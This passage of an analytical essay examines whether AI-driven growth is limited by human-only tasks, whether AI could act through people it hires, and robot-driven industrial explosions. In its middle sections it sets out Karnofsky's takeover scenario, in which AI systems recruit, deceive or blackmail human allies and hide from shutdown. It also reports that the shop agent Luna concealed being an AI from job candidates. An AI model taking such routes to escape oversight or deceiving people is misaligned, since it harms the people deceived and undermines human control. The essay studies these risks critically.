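If Φ is above one, growth eventually explodes even if the share of tasks left to people never quite reaches zero. By the same rough formula, Φ is about 1 when σ is 0.3, people improve by 0.5 percent a year, total output grows by 3 percent and firms automate 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Raising the automation rate to 4 percent, as in computers, brings Φ to about 2. Keeping the slower rate but raising σ to 0.5 brings it to about 1.3. Φ is therefore close to one even at the slower rate, and the published estimates of substitution are too far apart to show whether it is above or below.

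### Where the freed workers go

The small gains from free software and free cognitive work depend on the assumption that everybody else's work stays the same. This hardly matters for software. But if AI did all cognitive work, many of the people who used to do it would look for other jobs. Suppose they all moved into the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there. Labour in those tasks would double, and at σ = 0.3 output would rise by about 48 percent instead of 19 percent.

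By the same reasoning, output can grow more when very few tasks are left to people. If people do everything in an economy until machines take over 19 tasks out of 20, twenty times as many people can work on the one that remains. Even if no task can make up for any other, output can then grow twentyfold before the shortage of people stops it. With σ at 0.3, it can grow about seventyfold. American income per person took roughly 150 years to grow twentyfold at 2 percent a year, so an economy held back by weak links could still change as much as the American economy did over that period, though GDP is only one measure of change.

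This argument weakens Jones and Tonetti's examples more than their forecasts, because the full model lets workers move between tasks. Growth in the forecasts is slow because firms automate slowly. The argument is also somewhat weaker when applied to today's economy. By ChatGPT's count, people in private business perform only 19 percent of tasks. Cutting that share to 5 percent would put nearly four times as many people on each remaining task. With unlimited help from machines, output would then rise about fourfold if tasks cannot substitute for each other, and eight- or ninefold at σ = 0.3. Both increases are still far more than 19 percent.

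Workers also need time to change occupations, since a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models workers who have to search for new jobs. In its most extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030, even though pay in other occupations is 34 percent higher than it would have been without AI. The twentyfold figure therefore describes where an economy could end up after people had retrained, but not how long that would take.

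### Aiming at the bottleneck

Dominic Coey (2026) complains in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that a growth economist would have recognised every building block of Jones and Tonetti's model ten years ago. Coey calls the model a reasonable way to measure past automation, but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to bring rapid growth.

One of Coey's objections is that the model puts every new idea into a single stock, which improves machines at all tasks in fixed proportions, whereas real firms would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. Jones notes in his slides that weak links are scarce and so earn high returns, which gives firms a motive to do this. But firms had this motive throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti studied, so the historical rate of automation already reflects it. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to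 automate the tasks with high labour costs first. Coey's objection works only if AI makes research easier to aim than it used to be, which he does suggest. He thinks AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, and that this would change numbers that Jones and Tonetti hold fixed.

Coey would also add digital workers to the model as a third way of performing a task, alongside people and ordinary capital. Investment could increase their number quickly, whereas the human workforce grows by about 1 percent a year in the model. Mathematically, though, digital workers are just another kind of capital, and capital can already replace people in any task where it is productive enough. The proposal mainly changes the pattern of automation. Conventional machines require a new invention for each task, whereas a digital worker could take over a great many tasks at once, so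 the most difficult ones might not take decades to automate.

This would matter most for AI research. Jones and Tonetti do not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so their model cannot represent AI systems that build better AI systems. Korinek and colleagues do let AI speed up research, and find that by 2030 this raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent even in their extreme scenario. Research in their model still needs physical work, such as running experiments, which people do at the old speed. However, they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation and say their result is probably a lower bound, so it cannot rule out the self-improvement that Coey has in mind.

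Coey's remaining suggestion is to account for people working with AI, as they often do. Jones and Tonetti assume that a person or a machine performs each task alone. If better machines also make people faster at the bottleneck tasks, those tasks would hold the economy back less even though people still perform them. Coey admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

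### Fast growth from similar models

Other economists have built such models, and some produce fast growth even with weak links. Korinek and colleagues, who include Charles Jones, also assume that tasks cannot fully replace each other, and set the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 0.5. In their scenario where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy is growing by 15 percent a year by then, and GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. In their modest scenario, GDP is only 1.6 percent higher. Both scenarios use the same elasticity, so the difference comes entirely from assumptions about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much it will help. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and leave out advances in robotics.

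*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, starts with computing power and better algorithms and connects them to the automation of work, and then to the wider economy. Users can change its assumptions in an interactive version. Jones and Tonetti list it among the works showing that explosive growth is possible if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. The conclusion depends mostly on that condition. A model of this kind can show how investment in AI leads to fast growth, but it cannot show that the last human tasks can be automated.

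Growth may become explosive even if the last tasks are automated slowly. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, models firms that automate tasks by collecting data. The last tasks are always automated slowly, so the share left to people keeps falling, but at an ever lower rate. Yet once the economy can also accumulate capital, growth becomes explosive, while wages stagnate in the long run. Jones and Tonetti's middle path also leads to explosive growth when machines improve quickly. So a long tail of difficult tasks is not enough to show that growth will stay moderate. That also depends on how fast the tail shrinks and how much machines improve in the meantime.

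### Checking as the last human task

Some people expect growth to be limited by how much AI output people can check. AI systems can write a contract, a program or a research paper much faster than a person can make sure it is right, so as writing gets faster, checking becomes a larger share of the total work. Jones makes a related point in the essay with the same title as the slides, where he notes that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to choose which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

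The arithmetic is the same as for one task in 20. If checking takes a tenth of the time that a job takes now, and AI does the rest instantly, each person can finish ten times as many jobs. That gain is large, but further improvements to the AI that writes the contracts add nothing to it. Output then grows only if people check faster or more people do the checking.

Unlike the other weak links, human checking can be skipped, as when a firm uses a contract that no one has read. The firm can also have a second AI system do the checking, or rely on automatic tests where they exist. The need for human checking therefore depends partly on how much risk people will accept, and partly on whether the law requires a person to take responsibility. Skipping the check saves the firm time, but any errors cause losses later, perhaps for someone else. Unless institutions enforce it, checking is therefore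 a weaker limit on growth than wiring a building or caring for a patient. Weak links are also not a protection in themselves, since Jones warns that they may speed up harm even as they slow the benefits.

### What the disagreement turns on

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that one missing task can hold back the rest. They disagree about how soon those tasks will stop depending on people. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to how soon robots will be capable enough. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker around the end of this decade, whereas Jones's slower case implies the 2040s or later. On this view, most of the weak links left after that would be things like energy, and σ would no longer measure how much the economy depends on people.

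This is the right place to look, but the evidence for the early date is thin. Bayesian Investor relies mainly on the growing length of the computer tasks AI can complete, and assumes the trend will carry over to physical work. Robots that handle objects well in a laboratory give this assumption some support, but they don't show that firms can build millions of robots that work reliably in people's homes.

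For the next year or two, GDP will be a poor guide to which scenario is unfolding, because almost all the differences between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios appear after 2027. They note that the small effects of AI on employment so far are consistent with both a modest future and the very beginning of an extreme one.

If AI makes programming nearly free and software's share of GDP falls, that would be evidence that σ is low. A sharp rise in the share of income going to computing would suggest that machines were taking over new tasks faster than their prices were falling, which would break with the pattern since 2000. Wages would also be evidence. Jones expects them to rise in jobs where AI takes over most tasks but not all, as radiologists' pay has done, and to fall where it takes over everything, as may happen to Uber drivers.

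Better records of automation would help most. The data Jones and Tonetti used end in 2017 for carmaking, retail, software and computers, and in 2023 for private business as a whole, so they contain almost nothing about recent AI. Researchers who visited workplaces and recorded which tasks people still performed could replace ChatGPT's estimates for the past, and could show whether the rate has since moved from about 2 percent a year towards the computer industry's 4 percent.

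Jones and Tonetti think people will probably go on rewiring renovated buildings, running kindergarten classrooms and helping patients with dementia through confused nights for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. Because of that qualification, the forecast could still be right if confused patients needed a person, since their care may not limit growth. It would be harder to defend if people were still better at rewiring, because any growing economy needs electricians.

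## The view that AI can act through people it pays, persuades or directs

Some researchers conclude that an AI system's lack of hands hardly limits it, because it could pay, persuade or direct people to do physical work. Anyone with money and a phone can hire an electrician, for example. The weak-link models describe how much a whole economy can produce, and a shortage of workers might hold back that total for decades even if an AI system could still get a particular cable laid or parcel delivered.

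### Recruiting through the internet

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He leaves aside why AI systems would turn against people, assumes that developers keep building systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether those systems could succeed even if they were no cleverer than humans.

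His answer starts with an estimate of how many copies of an AI system could be run. Suppose that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing used for training could then run copies for a total of 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds. That is about 300 million years, so the developer could run some 300 million copies for a year each. They would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and each could do whatever a person can do from a computer. If the copies earned money and rented more machines, there could soon be billions of them.

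People could still unplug the servers, so the systems would need somewhere safe to run, which Karnofsky calls an AI headquarters. He expects them to get one through human allies. They could pay these allies with inventions or trading strategies, deceive them, blackmail them, or sincerely promise to treat them well once AI systems were in charge. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, and the authorities would see only ordinary businesses. Or the systems could stay on a company's own servers and make it look as if they were working normally. He asks people who doubt that software without a body could be dangerous to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

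The headcount is a rough guess, and systems that reason at length would need more computing power per copy. But even a hundredth of the estimate would be three million skilled workers. The recruiting is harder to believe. The comparison with another planet works only if people on Earth keep trading with the strangers and keep the connection open. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively objects that the story of AI researchers turning on their employer leaves out geopolitics and the messiness of events. A government that suspected a rival's AI of buying property through front companies would have reason to investigate.

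Karnofsky also considers a world where people run very few human-level systems and leave most computers free for other uses. He thinks this could be dangerous too, because a single system that broke into some servers could make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people and start earning money. This scenario is easier to believe in one respect, because the system needs only a few allies at first.

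### Handing over control

*Takeover Not Required* (2025) tells a story in which people willingly give AI systems control of power grids, finance and the internet, so the systems don't have to hide as they do in Karnofsky's story. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay as its author's own view. A system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be the best available at most tasks, and firms connect the best system they can afford to whatever makes money. In 2016, for example, Google used a DeepMind system to manage energy use in its data centres and cut the energy needed for cooling by 40 percent.

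The essay also predicts that competition will remove human oversight. In its example, two investment firms have equally good AI traders. One firm employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it. The other follows its system blindly and can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm earns far more.

Switching the AI off then becomes harmful. A hospital that uses AI to save 200 patients a week instead of 100 can't go back without losing 100 patients a week whom it could have saved. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government briefly considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary dimming of lights for one minute. MIRI's essay concludes that people could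 physically shut down a dangerous system but that nobody should expect them to agree to it.

The trading firms are a convenient example because trades take seconds, the results come in quickly, and most of the losses fall on the firm that made the mistake. A blackout hurts everyone, so a regulator has a reason to demand the same checks from every grid operator, and careful operators then needn't worry about careless competitors. Governments also sometimes shut things down quickly. On 11 September 2001, American authorities ordered all civilian aircraft to land, and the skies were nearly empty within hours. But by then everyone could see the attack on television. The essay is more persuasive about a threat that experts still dispute, which is the kind it predicts.

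### Hands for hire

In February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo opened RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can post tasks, choose workers and pay them. Liteplo said 10,000 people signed up within 48 hours, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* found some 73,000 users but only a few dozen postings, and The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported more than 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents.

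The best early data come from Mehta and Deshkumar's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), for which they downloaded every visible posting on 20 February. By then the site reported 539,000 registered workers but had only 303 postings. Its homepage advertised 12,049 tasks, which is exactly the number of workers those postings asked for. For example, one posting seeking 500 people to follow a social media account counted as 500 tasks. The same counting method probably explains the "more than 11,000 job ads" that Semafor reported. Even by that count, there were about 45 registered workers for every task.

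The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the postings offered under $10. Posters had marked 37 tasks as completed, but 35 had no record of anyone filling the job. For one task, one of the two researchers followed an Instagram page and sent a screenshot, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent named Adi did offer him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic. When he hesitated, it sent ten messages in 24 hours.

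It is much harder to tell how many of these tasks an AI agent started. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the 303 postings to channels meant for software rather than to the ordinary website. Some show clear signs of automation. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. Another operation hired people to phone an organisation and send the answers to a web address where a program collected them. But a person could have written the program that made those postings, and an agent could have used the ordinary website, so agents might have started far fewer than 99 of the tasks, or more than 99. The site's labels were no help, because nearly every posting, including all 99, was labelled "human".

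The labels were more informative by 31 May, when YeckehZaare (2026) took a new sample for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*. Of 779 tasks, all but one of them on RentAHuman, 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, or a link to one. These came from only 20 names, and the labels were still unverified. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. Three quarters of the tasks with an agent or bot label involved doing something in the physical world, compared with 45 percent of the tasks with a human label. This would fit with agents hiring people mainly for physical work, but YeckehZaare treats the comparison as exploratory because so few requesters account for the 72.

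RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, so this market is short of work rather than workers. That supports part of Karnofsky's case, because many people are willing to take small jobs from an unknown employer for little money. The site provides no evidence that an agent can organise strangers for months on something difficult, and registering is so easy that many of the profiles may belong to people who were just curious. The low traffic doesn't show that agents rarely hire people, because, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out, an agent can also hire through older freelance sites such as Upwork.

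### Shops with an AI manager

Running a shop is a better test of whether an AI system can direct people over a long period. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, an experiment it described in *Project Vend*. People from the company Andon Labs restocked the shop. The model found suppliers and set prices, but the shop lost money. The model sold some goods at a loss and gave discounts to Anthropic's staff, who were nearly all of the shop's customers.

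Andon Labs has since opened businesses to the public, including Andon Market in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It also hired two full-time workers to handle operations in the shop (Fortune, 2026). It monitors the shop through security cameras and communicates by email and phone. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on Luna's judgement alone.

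Luna had little trouble finding people. According to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, it chose not to tell job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. This is a real, low-stakes example of an AI system getting human help by hiding what it is, as Karnofsky predicted.

The shop has done badly. After about five months, just over $60,000 of the budget was left and sales had brought in around $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Running Luna had cost roughly as much as the shop took in. One of its books, *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, was priced at $48 instead of the usual $25.

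In August, Luna fired a worker for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote months earlier. People at Andon Labs noticed, told Luna to search its memory for its own rules, and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Stan writes that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

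Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. Fortune reported that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona cost at least as much to run as the café took in. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese report, gives one likely reason. Over the summer, Mona stopped ordering fresh food because the café was throwing away unsold pastries. The only food left was a chocolate ball wrapped in plastic, and people who came in for lunch walked out.

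Petersson exaggerates in describing these businesses as having no human decision-makers. People at the lab started the review that led to the dismissal, and they had the final say. etailment notes that they also had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law unless the staff watched for it. The description is about right for everyday matters, since the AI managers decided what to sell and whom to hire, while people worked behind the counter.

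The failures came mostly from poor pricing, poor ordering and a bad memory, and none came from a shortage of willing staff. So these experiments support the claim that an AI can easily find people to act for it, but they also show that hiring people is much easier than using them well. Better models may fix some of these problems. Petersson says more ruthless models have made more profit in tests, which suggests that Luna's losses partly reflect how considerate it is towards people.

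### Whether being needed gives people power

Flint's remark that the people inside a system generally cannot steer or stop it fits the café fairly well. The baristas can see customers leave, but Mona decides what to order. By contrast, an older idea about politics is that rulers have to pay some attention to what workers, soldiers and taxpayers want, because rulers need them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds on that idea. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they might refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines supply the revenue and the force, these incentives disappear, even if no AI system disobeys. In *The Intelligence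 Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this future to oil-dependent countries, where governments often neglect their people because the money comes from elsewhere. Damon Binder also expects automation to weaken workers' and citizens' power over their rulers.

These claims are compatible with Flint's if he is talking about individuals. An army can easily replace one soldier who refuses an order, but a regime may fall if most of its soldiers refuse.

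But being needed has often not been enough to give people power, even in large groups. After the Black Death, labour was scarce across Europe. In England wages rose, despite laws meant to hold them down, but in much of eastern Europe landlords eventually tied peasants to the land. Landlords in both regions needed workers badly, but those in the east had more power to stop them from leaving. Oil states also differ in how they treat their citizens. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has continued to treat its citizens well. People can therefore keep some power over a state that no longer depends on their work, if their institutions are strong enough and last.

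Workers on RentAHuman are in a weak position by any of these standards. Dozens of people have registered for each place, they have no obvious way to organise, and they usually see only a description of the task, not its purpose. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) recalls that the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned some forty years ago that a company could lose all its people without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. Workers who don't know that their client is an AI agent can hardly refuse the work for that reason.

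The staff at Andon Market have more protection because a company employs them and must obey the law. Their power comes from a human employer that can overrule Luna rather than from Luna's need for them.

Ajeya Cotra thinks it matters a great deal how many people an AI system needs. Today's systems depend on the willing work of millions of people across their supply chains. A system that needed only a few hundred people could bribe or coerce them. At a million dollars a year each, 300 people would cost $300 million, which a large group of capable AI systems might well be able to earn. Three million people would cost $3 trillion, or about a tenth of American GDP.

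A secret is also harder to keep when more people know it. If each person who knows the truth has a 1 percent chance of telling the authorities, and they decide independently, a group of 30 has a 74 percent chance (0.99³⁰) of keeping the secret. For a group of 300, the chance is 5 percent. A conspiracy of a few hundred would probably fail unless the recruits were unusually loyal or frightened, or did not know what they were part of.

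That last possibility weakens the protection that comes from an AI needing many people. Millions of miners, electricians and chip engineers could keep a hostile AI system running for years if they thought they were working for ordinary companies. Cotra's distinction matters most once the hostility is obvious and people have to choose whether to keep working. Some would continue because their hospitals and banks would depend on the same system, a concern raised in the MIRI essay. But a system that had to persuade millions of people would run a far bigger risk than one that needed only a few hundred. Many who expect AI to direct human labour also expect robots to take over that work later, in which case the number of people needed would fall over time.

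### Whose delivery it was

An account called Clawdia on RentAHuman once asked for someone to deliver a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. The request came through the channel for AI agents, and Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that a person had reviewed it, though they could not rule out that someone had. Suppose nobody had reviewed it, and a courier made the delivery without knowing the client was an AI.

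There is a good case for calling this the agent's own act. It chose the item, the recipient, the place and the time, and any competent courier could have made the delivery. The law often treats people this way. Someone who sends a poisoned cake by an unsuspecting messenger is guilty of the poisoning, and the messenger is not. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* similarly argues that AI agents are capable of physical crimes through the people they hire. On this view, the agent is the real cause of what the courier does, and a highly capable system could change a great deal in the physical world without a body of its own.

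The delivery still depended on a courier who could have refused, fallen ill, asked what was in the bag or taken it to the police. RentAHuman could have removed the posting, and whoever gave Clawdia its account and money could presumably have taken them away. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that under the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, the human user and the AI might both count as agents in a chain of delegation. The delivery would then be partly the user's act, even if the user never heard of it.

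The first argument is better on who chose the delivery, and the second is better on whether human intermediaries were involved. They plainly were, since a person can be essential to an effect without having chosen it. How much the agent's need for a courier protects people depends on what the courier knew. If the package was dangerous and the courier knew it, the agent would have needed someone willing to do harm. A deceived courier would have had no reason to refuse, so needing one would have protected nobody.

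## The view that machines could replace people throughout production

An AI system that could build and repair its own robots would not need to hire a courier. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how machines might gain this ability in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In an industrial explosion, robot factories would build more and better robot factories, which would do the same.

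Davidson and Hadshar divide the automation of physical work into three stages. AI first directs people who do the work, then robots and other actuators replace those people, and finally machines at a very small scale do the building. Davidson and Hadshar expect this process to begin only after AI has automated much of cognitive work, partly because physical work, unlike office work, leaves few documents for AI to learn from. They also expect it to go more slowly, because a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, but a company with a perfect robot design would need years to make millions of robots.

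### People directed by AI

In the first stage, a builder might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI system watch the job and advise on each step. Other systems would plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
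| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers change jobs once AI does their old ones |

The product is 12, which they round down. But the first two factors probably overlap, since a firm full of excellent workers will also be a productive firm. The third factor leaves out equipment, and twice as many people sharing the same cranes won't build twice as much. If the first factor is already part of the second, and doubling the workforce raises output by only half, the total is 3 times 1.5, or 4.5. Some readers thought the estimate was too low, because the best workers may be many times better than the average and the gaps between countries are much wider than those within one firm.

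The AI managers that Andon Labs put in charge of a shop and a café are early attempts at this kind of direction, and so far they have run both businesses badly. People do all the physical work in this stage, so AI would become more powerful but would still depend on them.

### Robots that build robots

In the second stage, a network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The network as a whole could reproduce, although no single robot would copy itself. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that, with today's hardware and plenty of AI to run it, a doubling might take about a year.

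In 2022, American manufacturing added a little under half as much value as its physical capital was worth. By one estimate based on this ratio, the stock of capital would double in about two years if all that value became new capital. The estimate ignores wages, and complex factories often take more than a year to build. But automated factories could shorten the doubling time by running all night, and better management by AI might cut it by a further factor of two to four.

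The other calculates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. That price assumes the maker can spread the cost of its factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, new factories would have to pay for themselves in one year, which would make the factory's share of a robot's cost ten times higher. Rushed construction would also cost more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

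*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar estimate. After subtracting $25,000 a year for electricity, maintenance and other running costs, it finds a yearly return of 200 percent on a $100,000 robot. Returns that high would attract heavy outside investment, so the number of robots could grow faster than their own earnings would allow.

These payback times value a robot's work at a human wage. Investors would rush in because of that wage, but with hundreds of millions of robots for hire, the price of manual work would fall towards the cost of owning and running a robot, and each new one would take longer to pay off. The factory comparison avoids this problem but leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturers depend on. Davidson and Hadshar are also less definite than their headline figure suggests. For the real world, as opposed to their simplified scenario,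 they expect initial doubling times of "a few years", and note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

### How fast an economy could copy itself

Damon Binder's calculation includes the suppliers. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For example, the entry for aluminium smelting shows how much electricity, ore and machining goes into the metal, and the entry for aircraft shows how much aluminium goes into a plane. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The American government surveys businesses every five years to build the tables, and the latest detailed set covers 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.

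Binder gives the main results in his August essay, which refers to 402 industries. The technical work is in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a four-part series also published in 2026. The series uses the 398 sectors for which the tables track both an industry and its main product.

An economy with only one good, which serves as both material and machine, shows how the calculation works. The numbers here are invented. Each unit of yearly output uses up 0.4 units of the good and needs 0.8 units of capital. Capital wears out at 10 percent a year, so replacing it takes another 0.08. That leaves 0.52 units, and if all of it becomes new capital,

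growth = (1 − 0.4 − 0.08) ÷ 0.8 = 0.65

or 65 percent a year. With continuous reinvestment, output doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.65 = 1.07 years, or about 13 months.

If each unit of yearly output also needs one worker, and there are 100 workers, output can grow only to 100. At that point, production uses up 40 units and another 8 replace worn-out capital. The other 52 could become new machines, but nobody would be free to run them, so people consume the 52 and growth stops. If the workforce grew by 1 percent a year, output would too, and equipping the new workers would take less than one of the 52 units. Real economies also grow by finding ways to use less labour, but are otherwise similar. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

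Growth resumes if machines can replace the workers. If the robots and computers needed for each unit of output take 0.05 units to build and wear out at the same rate as other capital, growth is (1 − 0.4 − 0.085) ÷ 0.85, or 61 percent a year. If they take ten times as much output to build, growth is 36 percent a year, and output still doubles in just under two years.

With hundreds of goods, the sum becomes a problem about proportions. If steel output grows faster than machine-building, steel piles up, and if machine-building tries to grow faster, it runs out of steel. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* sets out John von Neumann's version, in which an economy is a list of activities that each consume some goods and produce others. Binder looks for the mix of industries that lets all of them grow at the same rate, as fast as possible, with nothing left over for consumption:

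x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry, A the goods each one uses up per unit of output, D the goods that replace its worn-out capital, and B the capital it needs. The largest possible g is the fastest rate at which the economy can copy itself. With a single good, the equation reduces to the sum above.

This method treats weak links as a stricter limit on output than Jones and Tonetti do. They let a plentiful input partly make up for a scarce one, while Binder's basic tables allow no substitution between goods. Growth is still fast because the economy can make more of every input, including workers, and because it needs only the tasks that go into making more machines. Kindergartens and dementia care would therefore not hold it back, though wiring buildings might.

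The series finds these doubling times, in years, as it adds one cost after another:

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as now | Plants run day and night, with realistic stops | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers at a price | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
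| Some output consumed | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. In the essay he rounds this to a doubling time of about one year, well under two years with construction delays, and 20 months if people consume half of the output. In the table's last row, where people consume a little under half, the doubling time is 26 months when production runs day and night.

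Delays do more harm in a fast-growing economy because materials tied up in a half-built factory could have been used to expand production elsewhere. In the one-good economy, if every new machine took a year to enter service, growth would drop from 65 to about 40 percent. The series assumes average delays of a month for equipment and six months for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

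All this assumes the production methods of 2017, which firms designed around expensive human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments, and replaces durable machines with cheaper ones that wear out sooner. It also brings back some older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which employed many more people than a modern one but tied up less capital per ton, making it the better design if robots are cheap. These changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, though Binder calls the estimate a grab bag of effects, each with its own uncertainty.

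### From remote work to factory work

The calculation assumes AI that can do all work, including physical work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots. Remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning and predictions about how objects move. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have used them to operate on patients, so machines can do skilled physical work if their operator is skilled enough.

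If operating a robot from another room counts as a remote job, the premise is true by definition. The difficult question is then when such an AI will exist. A system that kept dropping screws when operating a robot would not qualify, however much office work it had taken over. It would be most likely to fall short on robot hands, repairs and the unwritten know-how of experienced workers. Binder also notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not go, which suggests that it was slower or more expensive than sending someone.

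*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) models what would happen if physical tasks stayed harder to automate. In its example, computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years, but people keep earning money from the physical one for much longer, with their share of income falling to zero by year 100. Much of this wait comes from the slow growth of computing power. If it grew at 140 percent a year, the recent growth rate of American spending on AI computing, the 100 years would shrink to 23. The size of the gap between the two tasks is also an assumption, so the example shows only that a long period of human physical work is possible.

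The view also assumes that robots will be cheap. Binder assumes a price of $30,000 for a humanoid robot, which he points out has roughly the same kinds of parts as a car. Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus, although full-size robots have so far cost far more. At $30 an hour around the clock, a $30,000 robot would do $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks, but no robot on sale can yet do a human worker's job all day and night.

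The cost of the computing needed to run the robot is less certain. The series assumes that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so a $425,000 share of a data centre could replace more than a hundred workers. But the estimate behind that figure has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If the true requirement were a hundred times higher, the same hardware would replace only one or two people. Binder told a reader that costs a thousand times higher could be a strong drag on growth, though he wouldn't expect them to stay that high for long.

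The essay goes too far in saying that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. In the series, such an increase cuts the growth rate from 79 to 46 percent a year when plants run day and night. Output would still double in a year and a half, so the broad conclusion still holds.

### Starting with almost no robots

Today's economy has the wrong proportions for copying itself. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery would rise from about 1 percent of American output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to nearly 20. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore models the change from one mix to the other, using 71 broader sectors and keeping people's consumption at or above its present level.

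Machinery and metals double within months because so little of today's economy produces them. Energy grows slowest because it is already a large sector and power stations need a lot of capital. With half of output reinvested and a six-month construction delay, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and then only 2.3 more to double again. Tearing down offices and houses for parts would save a few months at most. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year.

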